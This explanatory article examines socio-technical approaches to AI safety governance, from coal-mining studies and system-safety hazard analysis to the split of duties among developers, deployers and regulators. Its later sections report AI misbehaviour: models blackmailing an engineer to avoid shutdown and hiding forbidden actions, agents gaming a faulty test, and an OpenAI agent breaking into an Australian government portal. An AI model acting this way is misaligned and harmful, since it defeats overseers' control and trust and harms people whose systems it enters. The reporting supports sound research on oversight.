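# Socio-technical approaches to AI safety governance: why developers and regulators depend on each other

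## What does it mean to call AI safety a socio-technical problem?

The socio-technical approach to AI safety is the view that the harm an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes or avoids depends not only on the trained program but also on the people who use the system, the organisations that build and buy it, the incentives those organisations face and the laws they work under. A narrower approach treats safety as an engineering problem that the company training the program can solve by improving it. Many authors who take the wider view conclude from it that neither companies nor governments can keep AI safe alone.

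### Origin in coal mining

The term "socio-technical" comes from research on the British coal industry after the Second World War. Coal was the country's chief source of power, but the newly nationalised mines were doing badly. Eric Trist, a founding member of the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for research on groups and work, studied the mines with Ken Bamforth, a former miner. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalled that output did not rise in step with mechanisation, men were leaving for factory jobs, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20 percent.

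Their 1951 paper described how a change in mining method affected the miners. Under the older "hand-got" method, a small team dug coal from a short face and did every task itself. Mechanised "longwall" mining spread the workers along a much longer face and split the job among three shifts, so no team could see the whole job. According to Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, a podcast episode on the paper, morale suffered, the men blamed one another, and managers who could no longer watch the entire operation added layers of supervision.

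This outcome was avoidable even with the new machines. In the Haighmoor seam in South Yorkshire, Bamforth found miners who used newer equipment but had rebuilt self-managing groups. They swapped roles and shifts among themselves, and had low absenteeism and few accidents. A later comparison in Durham measured the difference. The researchers matched two coal faces for conditions, equipment and personnel, so that only the organisation of the work differed. On the face run by self-managing groups, Trist reported, output was 25 percent higher, and accidents, sickness and absenteeism fell by half. A comparison in one coalfield cannot establish a general law, and the researchers favoured the method they were studying, but it is still good evidence that accident rates can differ greatly with the same machinery.

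New machines do not always destroy old teams. Allsop and Wray found in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working* that the miners' autonomy survived a series of new technologies and pay systems. The miners finally lost it when full automation brought in surveillance that let management see how they worked.

Trist's colleague Fred Emery drew a design principle, "joint optimisation", from the lesson of the mines. Engineers had usually designed the equipment first and then whatever organisation it seemed to require. Emery objected that equipment and work group depend on each other for the result, even though the equipment follows the laws of physics and the group has purposes of its own. An employer who perfects one and leaves the other to adjust therefore gets a worse overall result than one who designs them together.

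Emery wanted to reserve the word "socio-technical" for organisations whose output depends directly on materials and machines. He excluded "regulative" institutions, which deal with norms and the balance of power between groups. His definition covers a mine but probably not a parliament or a safety regulator. Later writers dropped the restriction, and studies of socio-technical systems now routinely count laws and regulations as parts of those systems.

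### Model, system and socio-technical system

The word has since become common in AI policy, where it is often used loosely. In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a 2024 brief for the research institute Data & Society, Chen and Metcalf point to government documents that leave it undefined and to technologists who use it to dismiss social difficulties as somebody else's job. They define it more strictly, as the claim that nobody can explain what a technology does in the world by studying the machine and its surroundings separately. This goes further than saying that technology affects society, which nearly everyone accepts. Chen and Metcalf treat the sociotechnical approach as a method of observation that complements technical testing, and they explicitly reject "sociotechnical" as a synonym for "ethical" or "good".

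Suppose a hospital gives its nurses a chatbot that answers questions about drug doses. The *AI model* is the trained program that takes in text and produces text, and it could also draft advertisements or school essays. The *AI system* is the model together with everything that makes it usable on the ward: the screen the nurse types into, the hospital's standing instructions to the chatbot, a filter that blocks certain answers, and perhaps a link to patient records. The *socio-technical system* is the AI system together with the nurses and doctors, the staffing of the night shift, any training the hospital paid for, the contract with the supplier, and the law that determines who pays when a patient is harmed. These parts together produce results that none of them produces alone.

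European law makes the same distinction between model and system. Under the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, a model is an essential component of a system but becomes one only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The Act gives different duties to those who provide models and those who provide systems, but the line between the two is not always clear. JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* notes that the Act defines a "general-purpose" AI model but never an AI model as such. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a survey of existing definitions, traces part of the difficulty to terms that researchers coined for much older kinds of software. A hospital that retrains a purchased model on its own records has changed the model as well as the system around it. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, raise a similar question. The European Commission says that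 an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system, since it usually has an interface.

A hospital case shows why the widest of the three terms is useful. Duke University Hospital introduced SepsisWatch, a machine-learning program that helps staff spot sepsis, a dangerous condition that is hard to diagnose. Its designers had thought carefully about physicians' diagnostic authority but had not considered that nurses and medical technicians would do most of the work of handling the program and interpreting its output. The program disrupted workflows and hierarchies, and according to Chen and Metcalf, it was effective partly because staff repaired the disruption by devising new ways to communicate. A test of the model's accuracy would not have shown any of this. Because the case is a single success that researchers studied closely, it does not show how often such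 repairs fail.

The same reasoning applies to an AI system's purpose. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) distinguishes "technical alignment", in which a system carries out its operator's intentions, from "sociotechnical alignment", which also asks whether those intentions serve the public. A dosing chatbot that does exactly what a cost-cutting hospital wants could be technically aligned and still serve patients poorly.

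### What each party knows and can change

The *developer*, the company that trained the model, knows most about how it made the model and how the model performed in its own tests. It can retrain, restrict or withdraw the model, but it knows little about the ward. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that this ignorance is inherent in building a general-purpose model, because engineers cannot anticipate, let alone test, every use that customers will find for it. The customers may know too little about the model's design to foresee how it could go wrong in their own setting.

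The hospital is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the system to use. It knows its patients and staffing, and decides which questions the chatbot may answer and who checks the answers. It usually cannot see how the developer trained the model. The nurses are the *users*. They are often the first to notice a strange answer. They can ignore it, double-check it or report it, but can seldom change the system.

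A *regulator* is a public body with legal power to set or enforce rules. Only a regulator can change everyone else's duties at once, but it depends heavily on companies' disclosures for what it knows. The developer knows far more about the model than those who oversee it, a gap economists call an information asymmetry. In *Answering Three Sociotechnical Questions*, Chen and Metcalf recommend mandatory transparency to narrow this gap. They also recommend ongoing evaluation of systems in real use, alongside audits of their technical performance.

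Two other kinds of organization work between companies and the law. *Public testing institutes*, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They can build expertise that an ordinary regulator lacks, but Britain and the United States have not required companies to use their tests. *Auditors* are outside bodies, often private firms, that check a company's claims. They can check only what they have access to, and their main power is to refuse approval. Hadfield and Clark count them among the "regulatory intermediaries", a term from regulatory theory for any party through which a regulator influences a company.

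### The technical and democratic deficits

Gillian Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, of the AI developer Anthropic, use two deficits to explain why companies and governments depend on each other. Rules that the state writes alone tend to have a *technical deficit*: they lack the detail an engineer needs to know what a system must do. Canada's toy regulations have this kind of detail. A soft toy fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of contact with a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. No AI law defines "fair", "robust" or "explainable" this precisely. Statisticians have several measures of fairness, and no system can satisfy all of them at once.

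Governments have usually hoped that industry would fill in the detail through standards bodies, private associations whose technical committees consist largely of engineers from the companies that will adopt the standards. Rules that industry writes alone suffer from what Hadfield and Clark call a *democratic deficit*, because private actors, whom the public cannot hold to account, end up making political choices. They do not object to private standards as such. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, produced safety standards for steam boilers, and nobody disputed the aim of preventing explosions on riverboats. Defining discrimination, however, does involve political choices. An international standards report of 2021 offers statistical measures of bias in AI, whereas elsewhere in the economy judges, juries and specialised regulators, who ultimately answer to the public, decide what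 counts as unlawful discrimination.

The strength of the democratic deficit argument therefore depends on how much of AI safety resembles the boiler case. The hospital chatbot resembles it only in part. Everyone agrees that the chatbot should not recommend a fatal dose, but people can reasonably disagree about how many patients it should send to an emergency department unnecessarily to miss one fewer heart attack. A developer who sets that number decides for all of them.

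Hadfield and Clark find both deficits in every current Western approach, because these approaches leave the details to industry, which has not even supplied them. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, a business sets objectives such as fairness, assesses impacts and keeps records, but decides for itself what the objectives mean in practice.

Hadfield and Clark's own survey includes a case that is awkward for the technical half of their argument. A Chinese standard for generative AI requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it ought to answer. A state that wants measurable rules can evidently get them, though China too relied on a technical standards committee, and the effect of these thresholds on the quality and cost of AI services remains unknown. The technical deficit is therefore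 better understood as a serious practical difficulty than as a permanent limit on what states can do. Hadfield and Clark use the two deficits to argue for regulatory markets, in which companies must buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators, but a reader can accept that the deficits exist and still doubt this solution. Clark also works for a company that such rules could cover.

### Three meanings of "cannot manage it alone"

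Saying that a company or a government cannot manage AI safety alone may mean that it lacks the ability, lacks the incentive, or has no right to decide for others. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another.

Ability depends on knowledge, skill and access. A developer lacks it if its tests could not have found the dangerous uses of a model on a hospital ward, and an agency lacks it if nobody on its staff can evaluate a model. The evidence is fairly concrete: which failures tests caught before release and which they missed, who could inspect what, and how many qualified people an agency employs. Ability can also increase, since agencies can hire and developers can improve their tests.

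A party that is fully able to act may still not do so, because acting would take money or time, or reduce its power. The National Coal Board did not dispute the Durham findings, which included a halving of accidents, but it gave priority to closing uneconomic pits and keeping the union's agreement to further mechanisation. Years earlier, a regional board had stopped the Haighmoor research because, according to Trist, its members feared the shift in power that self-managing groups would bring. Both boards were public bodies, so public ownership had not given them the incentive to act. To show that a company or regulator lacks the incentive, one has to look at what it does when safety conflicts with its own interest, because its technical competence is very weak evidence of its incentives.

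Who has the right to decide is a different kind of question. Even with perfect tests and the best intentions, a developer that set the chatbot's threshold for sending patients to hospital would be imposing a trade-off on people who never gave it the authority to do so. Accident statistics cannot settle whether that is acceptable. Answering that question requires an argument about legitimate authority, as well as facts about who bears the risk and how much those people disagree.

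Given these meanings, the two deficits cover less than they first appear to. The technical deficit concerns the ability of states, and the democratic deficit concerns the right of companies. The most familiar complaint about self-regulation is that a company will skimp on safety when a rival is close behind. That complaint is about incentives and doesn't follow from either deficit.

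## Is safety a property of the AI model or of the system around it?

A developer could build in safety, test for it and ship a safe model to every customer if safety were a property of the model alone, like its size. But improving the model will never be enough if safety also depends on where it is used, including the night staff on a particular hospital ward and the law on liability. The fullest argument for looking beyond the model comes from system safety, an engineering discipline that controls hazards across a whole system, including its people and management. Its best-known figure is Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who studied accidents in aircraft, spacecraft and other machines that run on software.

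### How reliable parts cause accidents

Engineers traditionally judged a machine's safety by estimating how often each component would fail and combining the estimates. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in *STPA Handbook*, a manual for a method of hazard analysis, that this procedure assumes the components operate independently, behave the same in isolation as in the assembled machine, and affect one another only directly, without feedback loops. Older electromechanical equipment met these conditions closely enough, but software often does not, because it lets designers connect so many parts that nobody can anticipate everything the system will do.

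The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is one of their examples. The spacecraft slowed its fall with descent engines, which its software had to shut off at landing. Sensors in the legs signalled touchdown, but they also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. This was normal for such sensors, but nobody wrote it into the software's requirements. Programmers had also made the software start early to even out the load on the processor. As a result, it registered the false signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface, even though the sensors, software and engines had all met their specifications.

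In a less serious case, a rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car moving with its engine off. The device worked as designed when ferries carried the cars, and the disabled cars brought the ferry system to a standstill.

Leveson therefore calls safety an *emergent property*, meaning that it comes from how the parts interact and no part has it alone. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology has applied her work to AI. The first lesson in Dobbe (2022), *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, is that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. The lander shows why it is not sufficient. So does facial recognition, because a more accurate system is more dangerous in the hands of people who want to persecute a minority. Dobbe (2025), *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, uses weather prediction in aviation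 to show that reliability is not necessary either. AI weather models make mistakes, but flights stay safe because crews receive fresh measurements and train for sudden changes.

These examples prove that accidents can happen without a broken part, but they don't show how often this happens. A pump with a cracked casing is still dangerous, no matter how well its operators communicate.

### Controllers, constraints and feedback

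If accidents can arise from interactions, preventing them means controlling the interactions as well as the parts. Leveson and Thomas describe this control as an engineering feedback loop. A *controller*, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on a process and receives feedback about the result. It must enforce *constraints*, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. If each airline chose its own best schedule, they might all try to land at Heathrow at 5 pm, so air traffic control imposes an order that the airlines would not reach separately.

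In Dobbe's summary, a controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to affect the process, a way to observe its state, and a process model, which represents how the process behaves. Accidents often happen when the process model is wrong. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, traces the lander's crash to such an error. Vibration from the unfolding legs produced a touchdown signal, so the onboard computer's process model showed the spacecraft on the ground while it was still in the air, and the computer issued the unsafe command to disable the thrusters.

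Controllers are themselves controlled. A pilot controls an aircraft, an airline controls pilots through training and schedules, and an aviation authority controls airlines through licences and inspections. Leveson calls this hierarchy the *safety control structure*. Rules and resources pass down it, while reports, test results and complaints pass up. For Dobbe, controls include a physical design that makes an action impossible, a regulation, and a workplace culture in which staff report problems. A failure far up the structure may look like an operator's mistake by the time it causes harm, so Leveson treats operator error as a product of the operator's environment.

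### A hazard analysis of the hospital chatbot

Leveson's method for finding such failures in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Thomas (2020), *STPA Introduction*, a set of teaching slides, divides it into four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify the scenarios that lead to losses. The chatbot that answers nurses' questions about drug doses can illustrate these steps. The hospital and its problems are fictional, so the example explains the method but doesn't test it.

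The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as a patient's death or injury from a wrong or delayed dose. They then look for hazards, which Leveson defines as states of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. One hazard is "a nurse is about to give a dose that nobody has checked against this patient's weight, age and kidney function", which can arise even when the chatbot's arithmetic is perfect. This is a better choice than "the chatbot gives a wrong answer", because a wrong answer that a pharmacist catches hurts nobody. It also converts directly into the constraint that no unchecked dose may reach a patient. Delay needs its own hazard, since a hospital could satisfy that constraint by checking doses so slowly that patients go untreated.

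Next the analysts draw the control structure. The nurse controls the treatment and learns from the patient's condition. Managers control the nurse's work through staffing, instructions and the decision whether to offer the chatbot, and they learn from incident forms. The developer controls the model through training and updates, and learns from its own tests and customers' complaints. A regulator controls both organisations through rules, penalties and orders to suspend a product, and learns what they must report to it. The diagram shows which connections are missing. In this hospital the incident forms stop at the managers' office, so the developer never learns what happens on the ward.

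The analysts then ask how each control action could be unsafe. Dobbe takes four types of control error from Leveson, and in the hospital each occurs at a different level.

| Type of control error | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|
| An action that is itself unsafe | A nurse gives a child the adult dose shown on the screen |
| A missing action | The regulator issues no warning after another hospital finds that the chatbot miscalculates some doses |
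| An action at the wrong time | The developer moves hospitals to a new version of the model before they have tested it |
| An action that ends too soon or lasts too long | The hospital stops double-checking doses after a month, while the chatbot stays in use |

Finally, they look for causes, assuming that each controller acted sensibly given what it believed. The nurse thought the chatbot had allowed for the child's weight because the previous version always asked for it, but the new version answers without asking. The developer did not know this mattered, since its test questions all included the patient's weight and the new version scored higher on them. The remedy is to retrain the model to ask, and to keep hospitals on the old version until they have tested the new one, but only the developer can do either. A hospital could build a form that requires a weight, but it would first have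 to know that the model had changed.

Managers ended the double checks because a month-long daytime trial had found no errors. During the trial, a pharmacist on the ward corrected mistakes without recording them, but there is no pharmacist at night. The safeguard is a second qualified person on the night shift who checks high-risk doses. Only the hospital can roster that person, though the developer can display a message telling the nurse to consult a colleague.

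The regulator issued no warning because it never heard about the miscalculation. The hospital that discovered it had told the developer, but their contract kept such faults confidential. With the right legal powers, a regulator can require every hospital and developer to report faults, whatever their contracts say, and can suspend the chatbot everywhere at once. A conscientious developer could warn its own customers, but it could not make its competitors warn theirs, and no hospital can give orders to another.

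Leveson and Thomas report that, in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. However, Leveson created the method, and a longer list of scenarios does not necessarily mean fewer accidents. STPA also attaches no probabilities to its findings, so a hospital that can afford only one safeguard gets little help in choosing. The result also depends on where analysts draw the system's boundary. Dobbe gives the example of software that predicts crime. Its designers may remove a statistical bias from its outputs, but analysts who examine only the software will not notice if officers keep making more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police and those arrests become training data for the next version.

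### Whether AI safety research draws the boundary too tightly

In a 2025 paper, Dobbe argues that much of AI safety research makes that mistake. He criticizes the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts produced ahead of a summit in Paris that February. The report defined the safety of an AI system as the property of "avoiding harmful outputs", and defined a system as one or more models together with components such as interfaces and content filters. Dobbe objects that the second definition leaves out the user, and so excludes remedies such as training requirements, working protocols and bans. He also argues that the first definition mistakes reliability for safety. Testing a model on its own can show whether it produces forbidden text, but not whether anyone comes to harm.

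Part of this disagreement is over words, because Dobbe uses "AI system" for what other authors call a socio-technical system. He also acknowledges that the experts recognised several of his points. Their report recommended system safety approaches, though not in its summary, and warned that test conditions differ from the real world. The report also discussed harm that malfunctioning AI may cause even when users intend none. Dobbe's more practical complaint is about responsibility for this harm. He argues that once developers know about a malfunction, they can foresee the harm and should not leave untrained users to catch it.

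Dobbe goes much further and concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Leveson used the phrase "curse of flexibility" to mean that software has no physical limits to stop designers from adding functions until nobody understands the result. Dobbe considers large generative models the extreme case and suggests that many safety-critical services should use simpler models instead. But his own example of weather prediction counts against such a general conclusion, because it shows that people can use an unreliable component safely if the surrounding system catches its errors. A hospital may be able to catch a chatbot's errors if it restricts the chatbot to one task. Dobbe's argument is considerably stronger for a model that will answer any question from anyone, because its errors are much harder to catch.

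The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson had already raised a political version of this complaint in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in July 2023. Large companies were investing in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products, and Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most capable models. Lazar and Nelson argued that the technical agenda guiding these efforts could not answer the critical questions, and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the present and future dangers of advanced AI. After a workshop Lazar helped organise, Stanford Ethics in Society reported his view that setting goals such as safety requires both deep technical work and an equally robust understanding of incentives and power.

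### What a model cannot know about its user

*AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, makes a more specific argument about misuse. It gives the example of a phishing email, which tricks its recipient into opening a harmful link. The email may say only that a project deadline is near and that the recipient should click to see the details. The harmful content is on the linked web page, which the model drafting the email has no access to. A developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails, including marketing and office reminders.

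Narayanan and Kapoor also find in other areas that the same request can be harmless or harmful, depending on facts the model does not have. A student's homework question looks like anyone else's. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask concerns ordinary synthetic biology. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. According to research they cite, true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

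They therefore think the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses already stop phishing, whether a person or an AI wrote the message. A company that hosts a model can review hundreds of requests from one account, which reveals far more than any single request. They would keep red teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses, as an early warning of new things criminals can do. They do not think it can show whether a model is open to misuse, because in their view every model can be misused.

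They concede that some material, such as sexual images of child abuse, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and they think training models to refuse requests for it is important. They make a similar exception for memorised copyrighted text. After publication, they corrected their position on non-consensual intimate images. A model cannot determine whether the person shown agreed, but they now think refusing all nude images is worthwhile because it does society much less harm than refusing all emails would. They claim less for their argument on bias, accidents and models that cheat on their tasks. They treat errors in legal or medical advice as outside their subject, but accept that studying the model makes sense for these. The dosing chatbot falls mostly into this last group.

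*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes supplying missing context by verifying users, for example through proof that they belong to a research institution or identity checks like those at banks. A biologist with the right credentials could then get an answer that an anonymous user could not. Such evidence is harder to fake than a claim typed into a chat window, but institutions outside the model have to provide it.

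Narayanan and Kapoor also had in mind a chatbot that receives one request at a time. An AI agent that writes the email, builds the page behind the link and sends the message has much more evidence of what its user is trying to do. Careful attackers can divide the work among several accounts or models, so the argument still holds for them, but it is weaker for careless attackers than it was in 2024.

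### What belongs in the model

In May 2024 Cullen O'Keefe, who writes on AI law and policy, replied with a post titled "AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property". O'Keefe agreed with many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but not with their slogan. Some safeguards work best in the model and others in the system or the setting where the model is used, so where to put each one has to be decided case by case.

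The hospital example supports him. Asking for a child's weight before recommending a dose is right on almost every ward in the world. If the developer trains the model to ask, thousands of hospitals don't each have to notice the problem and build a form. But the number of staff who should check a dose at night varies from ward to ward, so training can't settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor never called model-level work useless, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about where additional effort should go.

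A more fundamental objection is that the argument from missing context depends on there being a human wrongdoer. It offers little help with a model that itself works against the people in charge of it, for instance by hiding what it has done or resisting shutdown. Such a model would be dangerous in a bank, a laboratory or a hospital, even without a malicious user. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, holds that developers must shape an AI's motives well enough to prevent it from going rogue even when it could succeed. He treats limiting what an AI is able to do as a separate task.

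This objection also exposes a weakness in the system safety approach, which depends on feedback in every control loop. The lander's sensors gave its computer misleading readings, but they did not adapt to the engineers' checks, whereas a model that conceals its actions might. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's model, Claude, and other AI systems had already attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions (Lindsey, 2026). Newer models also do more of their problem-solving without writing it down, so the people who monitor them can learn less from their written reasoning.

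Even so, how much damage a model can do depends on its setting. A model that has no internet access or passwords, and whose internal activity is closely monitored, can do less than the same model running a company's servers. The objection shows only that some dangers originate in the model and travel with it.

The AI researcher David Krueger argued in a talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, that even this risk is partly social. Protection from human extinction is a common good, because everyone benefits from it and nobody earns enough by providing it. If a company could make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, nearly all of that risk would fall on other people. Krueger expects the temptation to deploy unsafe systems to be worst in what he calls the "ditch of danger", where a system is aligned (does what it should) well enough to make money but not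 well enough to be trusted. Nobody wants to deploy a system that is less aligned than this, because it is useless. Keeping people in charge of a system in the ditch causes long delays, because a machine can take its next step in milliseconds while an organisation may need weeks to discuss results and decide.

Krueger also doubts that perfect alignment would be enough. AI that faithfully served every user might produce something like anarchy, and AI that faithfully served its developer would concentrate power in one company. These are thought experiments, offered without data. They help explain why incentives and competition might lead people to build and release a dangerous model, but they don't help identify which models are dangerous. Someone still has to examine the models to find that out.

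### Does good behaviour travel with the model?

If training a model in one kind of situation made it behave well in all others, safety would be much closer to a property of the model. Experiments published in 2026 provide direct evidence on whether this happens.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on older Claude models that had sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, a model learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and that it could blackmail him. Others let models sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas, with sample answers in which the AI refrained from misbehaving. This reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the sample answers also explained the ethical reasons for refraining, the rate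 fell to about 3 percent.

More surprisingly, training also worked with conversations that hardly resembled the tests, in which a human faced the ethical dilemma and the AI could only give advice. These conversations brought the misbehaviour rate close to zero with about one twenty-eighth as much text as the researchers had needed with dilemmas like those in the tests. The resulting model also did best on a broader automated audit. In another experiment, the team trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AIs acting well. This lowered the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, and further experiments showed that such gains survived later stages of training.

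Good conduct can therefore carry over to unfamiliar situations, and only the developer can train a model in this way. But in the same research, training a model directly on dilemmas like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour in the tests but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, yet in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5. A developer that relied on the tests would have thought the problem was solved. Kutasov and colleagues say that their audits cannot rule out dangerous behaviour in situations nobody has tried, and they do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating.

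Other work supports the optimistic half of these findings, within limits. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also outperformed methods that 28 experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours developing. However, public tests could already measure all ten faults.

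By December, Lindsey was more pessimistic. He wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov's results, which showed that some methods carry over, though on older models and a limited set of tests. The failed first attempt in that work is itself a case of poor generalisation. Still, the tone had changed over a longer period. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, had judged most models of the time to be pretty well aligned and was seriously worried only about future ones, whereas a year later his colleagues were investigating real incidents.

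### The same model in different company

Leveson and Thomas warned against assuming that a component behaves the same in isolation as it does within the whole system. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides unusually direct evidence that this assumption can fail for AI agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. The Harvard Business School study comprised 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as an agent, and Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. Every agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests required a wrong answer. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code and failing, or by reporting the faulty test, or they could cheat by writing code to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

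Of the agents that worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Without retraining the model, Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of one another's work. Among those that saw that a teammate had cheated and that the automated check had accepted the result, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Agents did not need teammates to cheat. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence, and only 4 of 68 team members cheated when Vaid removed it. A deployer could easily write such a sentence without suspecting that it could affect the agents' honesty.

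Catching the cheats did not fully prevent further cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from an honest teammate worked well if they came early enough; in Leveson's terms, a late warning is an error of timing. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record showed no verdict on the earlier cheat, and 82 percent did if it showed that the check had accepted it.

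Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, and the rest 2 percent. When the networks moved on to a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But in a different experiment, which kept the agents in one continuous conversation, 70 percent of those who had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those who had not. The experiments do not show how often such outbreaks start in ordinary use. They covered only programming tasks with a faulty test, most of them used a single OpenAI model, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat.

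The results are also strong evidence that the model matters. In the same position, where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this, but warns against treating the result as a fixed ranking of models. In an earlier study by Hu and colleagues, which used a different set-up and older model versions, a Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than its OpenAI counterpart.

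## How do technical and social factors combine to cause harm?

A test of single agents would have missed most of the cheating that Vaid found in teams. Testing an AI system on its own can likewise miss harms that arise when people use it. To address this, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at the AI developer Google DeepMind divide safety tests into three layers in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). *Capability* tests examine what an AI system and its parts can do. *Human interaction* tests examine what happens to people who use the system or see its output. *Systemic impact* tests examine how the system affects institutions, the economy and the natural environment once it is widely used.

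The harm misinformation does depends on the model, the people who use it, and the society around them. A capability test can measure how often a chatbot states falsehoods. Whether readers believe the falsehoods depends on who they are and whether the product labels machine-written text, so researchers have to study people. Whether public knowledge suffers depends on such things as the strength of fact-checking institutions, which nobody can observe in a laboratory. Researchers can study these three layers at once rather than in sequence. Society also affects the model, for example when the opinions of the people who label training data change its behaviour.

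This division matters for governance because different parties hold the evidence for each layer. Weidinger and colleagues collected all the safety evaluations of generative AI they knew of up to October 2023. Most of these evaluations tested capabilities, and few studied users or institutions. The researchers thought this was partly because companies announcing new models mainly published capability tests. The survey is three years old and may not describe the field today.

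### What a model can do

Developers hold most of the evidence about capabilities, including training data, unreleased model versions and records of internal tests. Weidinger and colleagues therefore give them the main responsibility for testing capabilities. They also see good reasons for independent auditors to do this testing, but warn that outsiders may need new infrastructure and incentives before they can examine a company's unreleased systems. Anyone can test a released model through its public interface, but that reveals little about what other models do during training. In June 2026, for example, an agent in one of OpenAI's internal runs broke into an Australian government website.

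OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had assigned an AI agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what the agent did next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. It was running without the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the breach the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

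OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching through "billions" of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the portal's weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email was sent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September and called it "obviously unacceptable" (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

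The breach resulted from two technical faults. The agent had the skill to break in and no effective safeguard against doing so, and the portal had a weakness. The institute's website had kept the same agent out, so a more secure portal might have done so too. Social factors explain how such an agent reached a real government website and why the government took so long to find out. OpenAI ran the agent without the usual safeguards and discovered the breach only in retrospect. Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, up to 54 passed before the security team recorded the incident, and at least 29 more passed before it told the agency. Services Australia, which ran the portal, might have noticed the intrusion itself, but the tabled documents show its staff starting to investigate only after they read the email.

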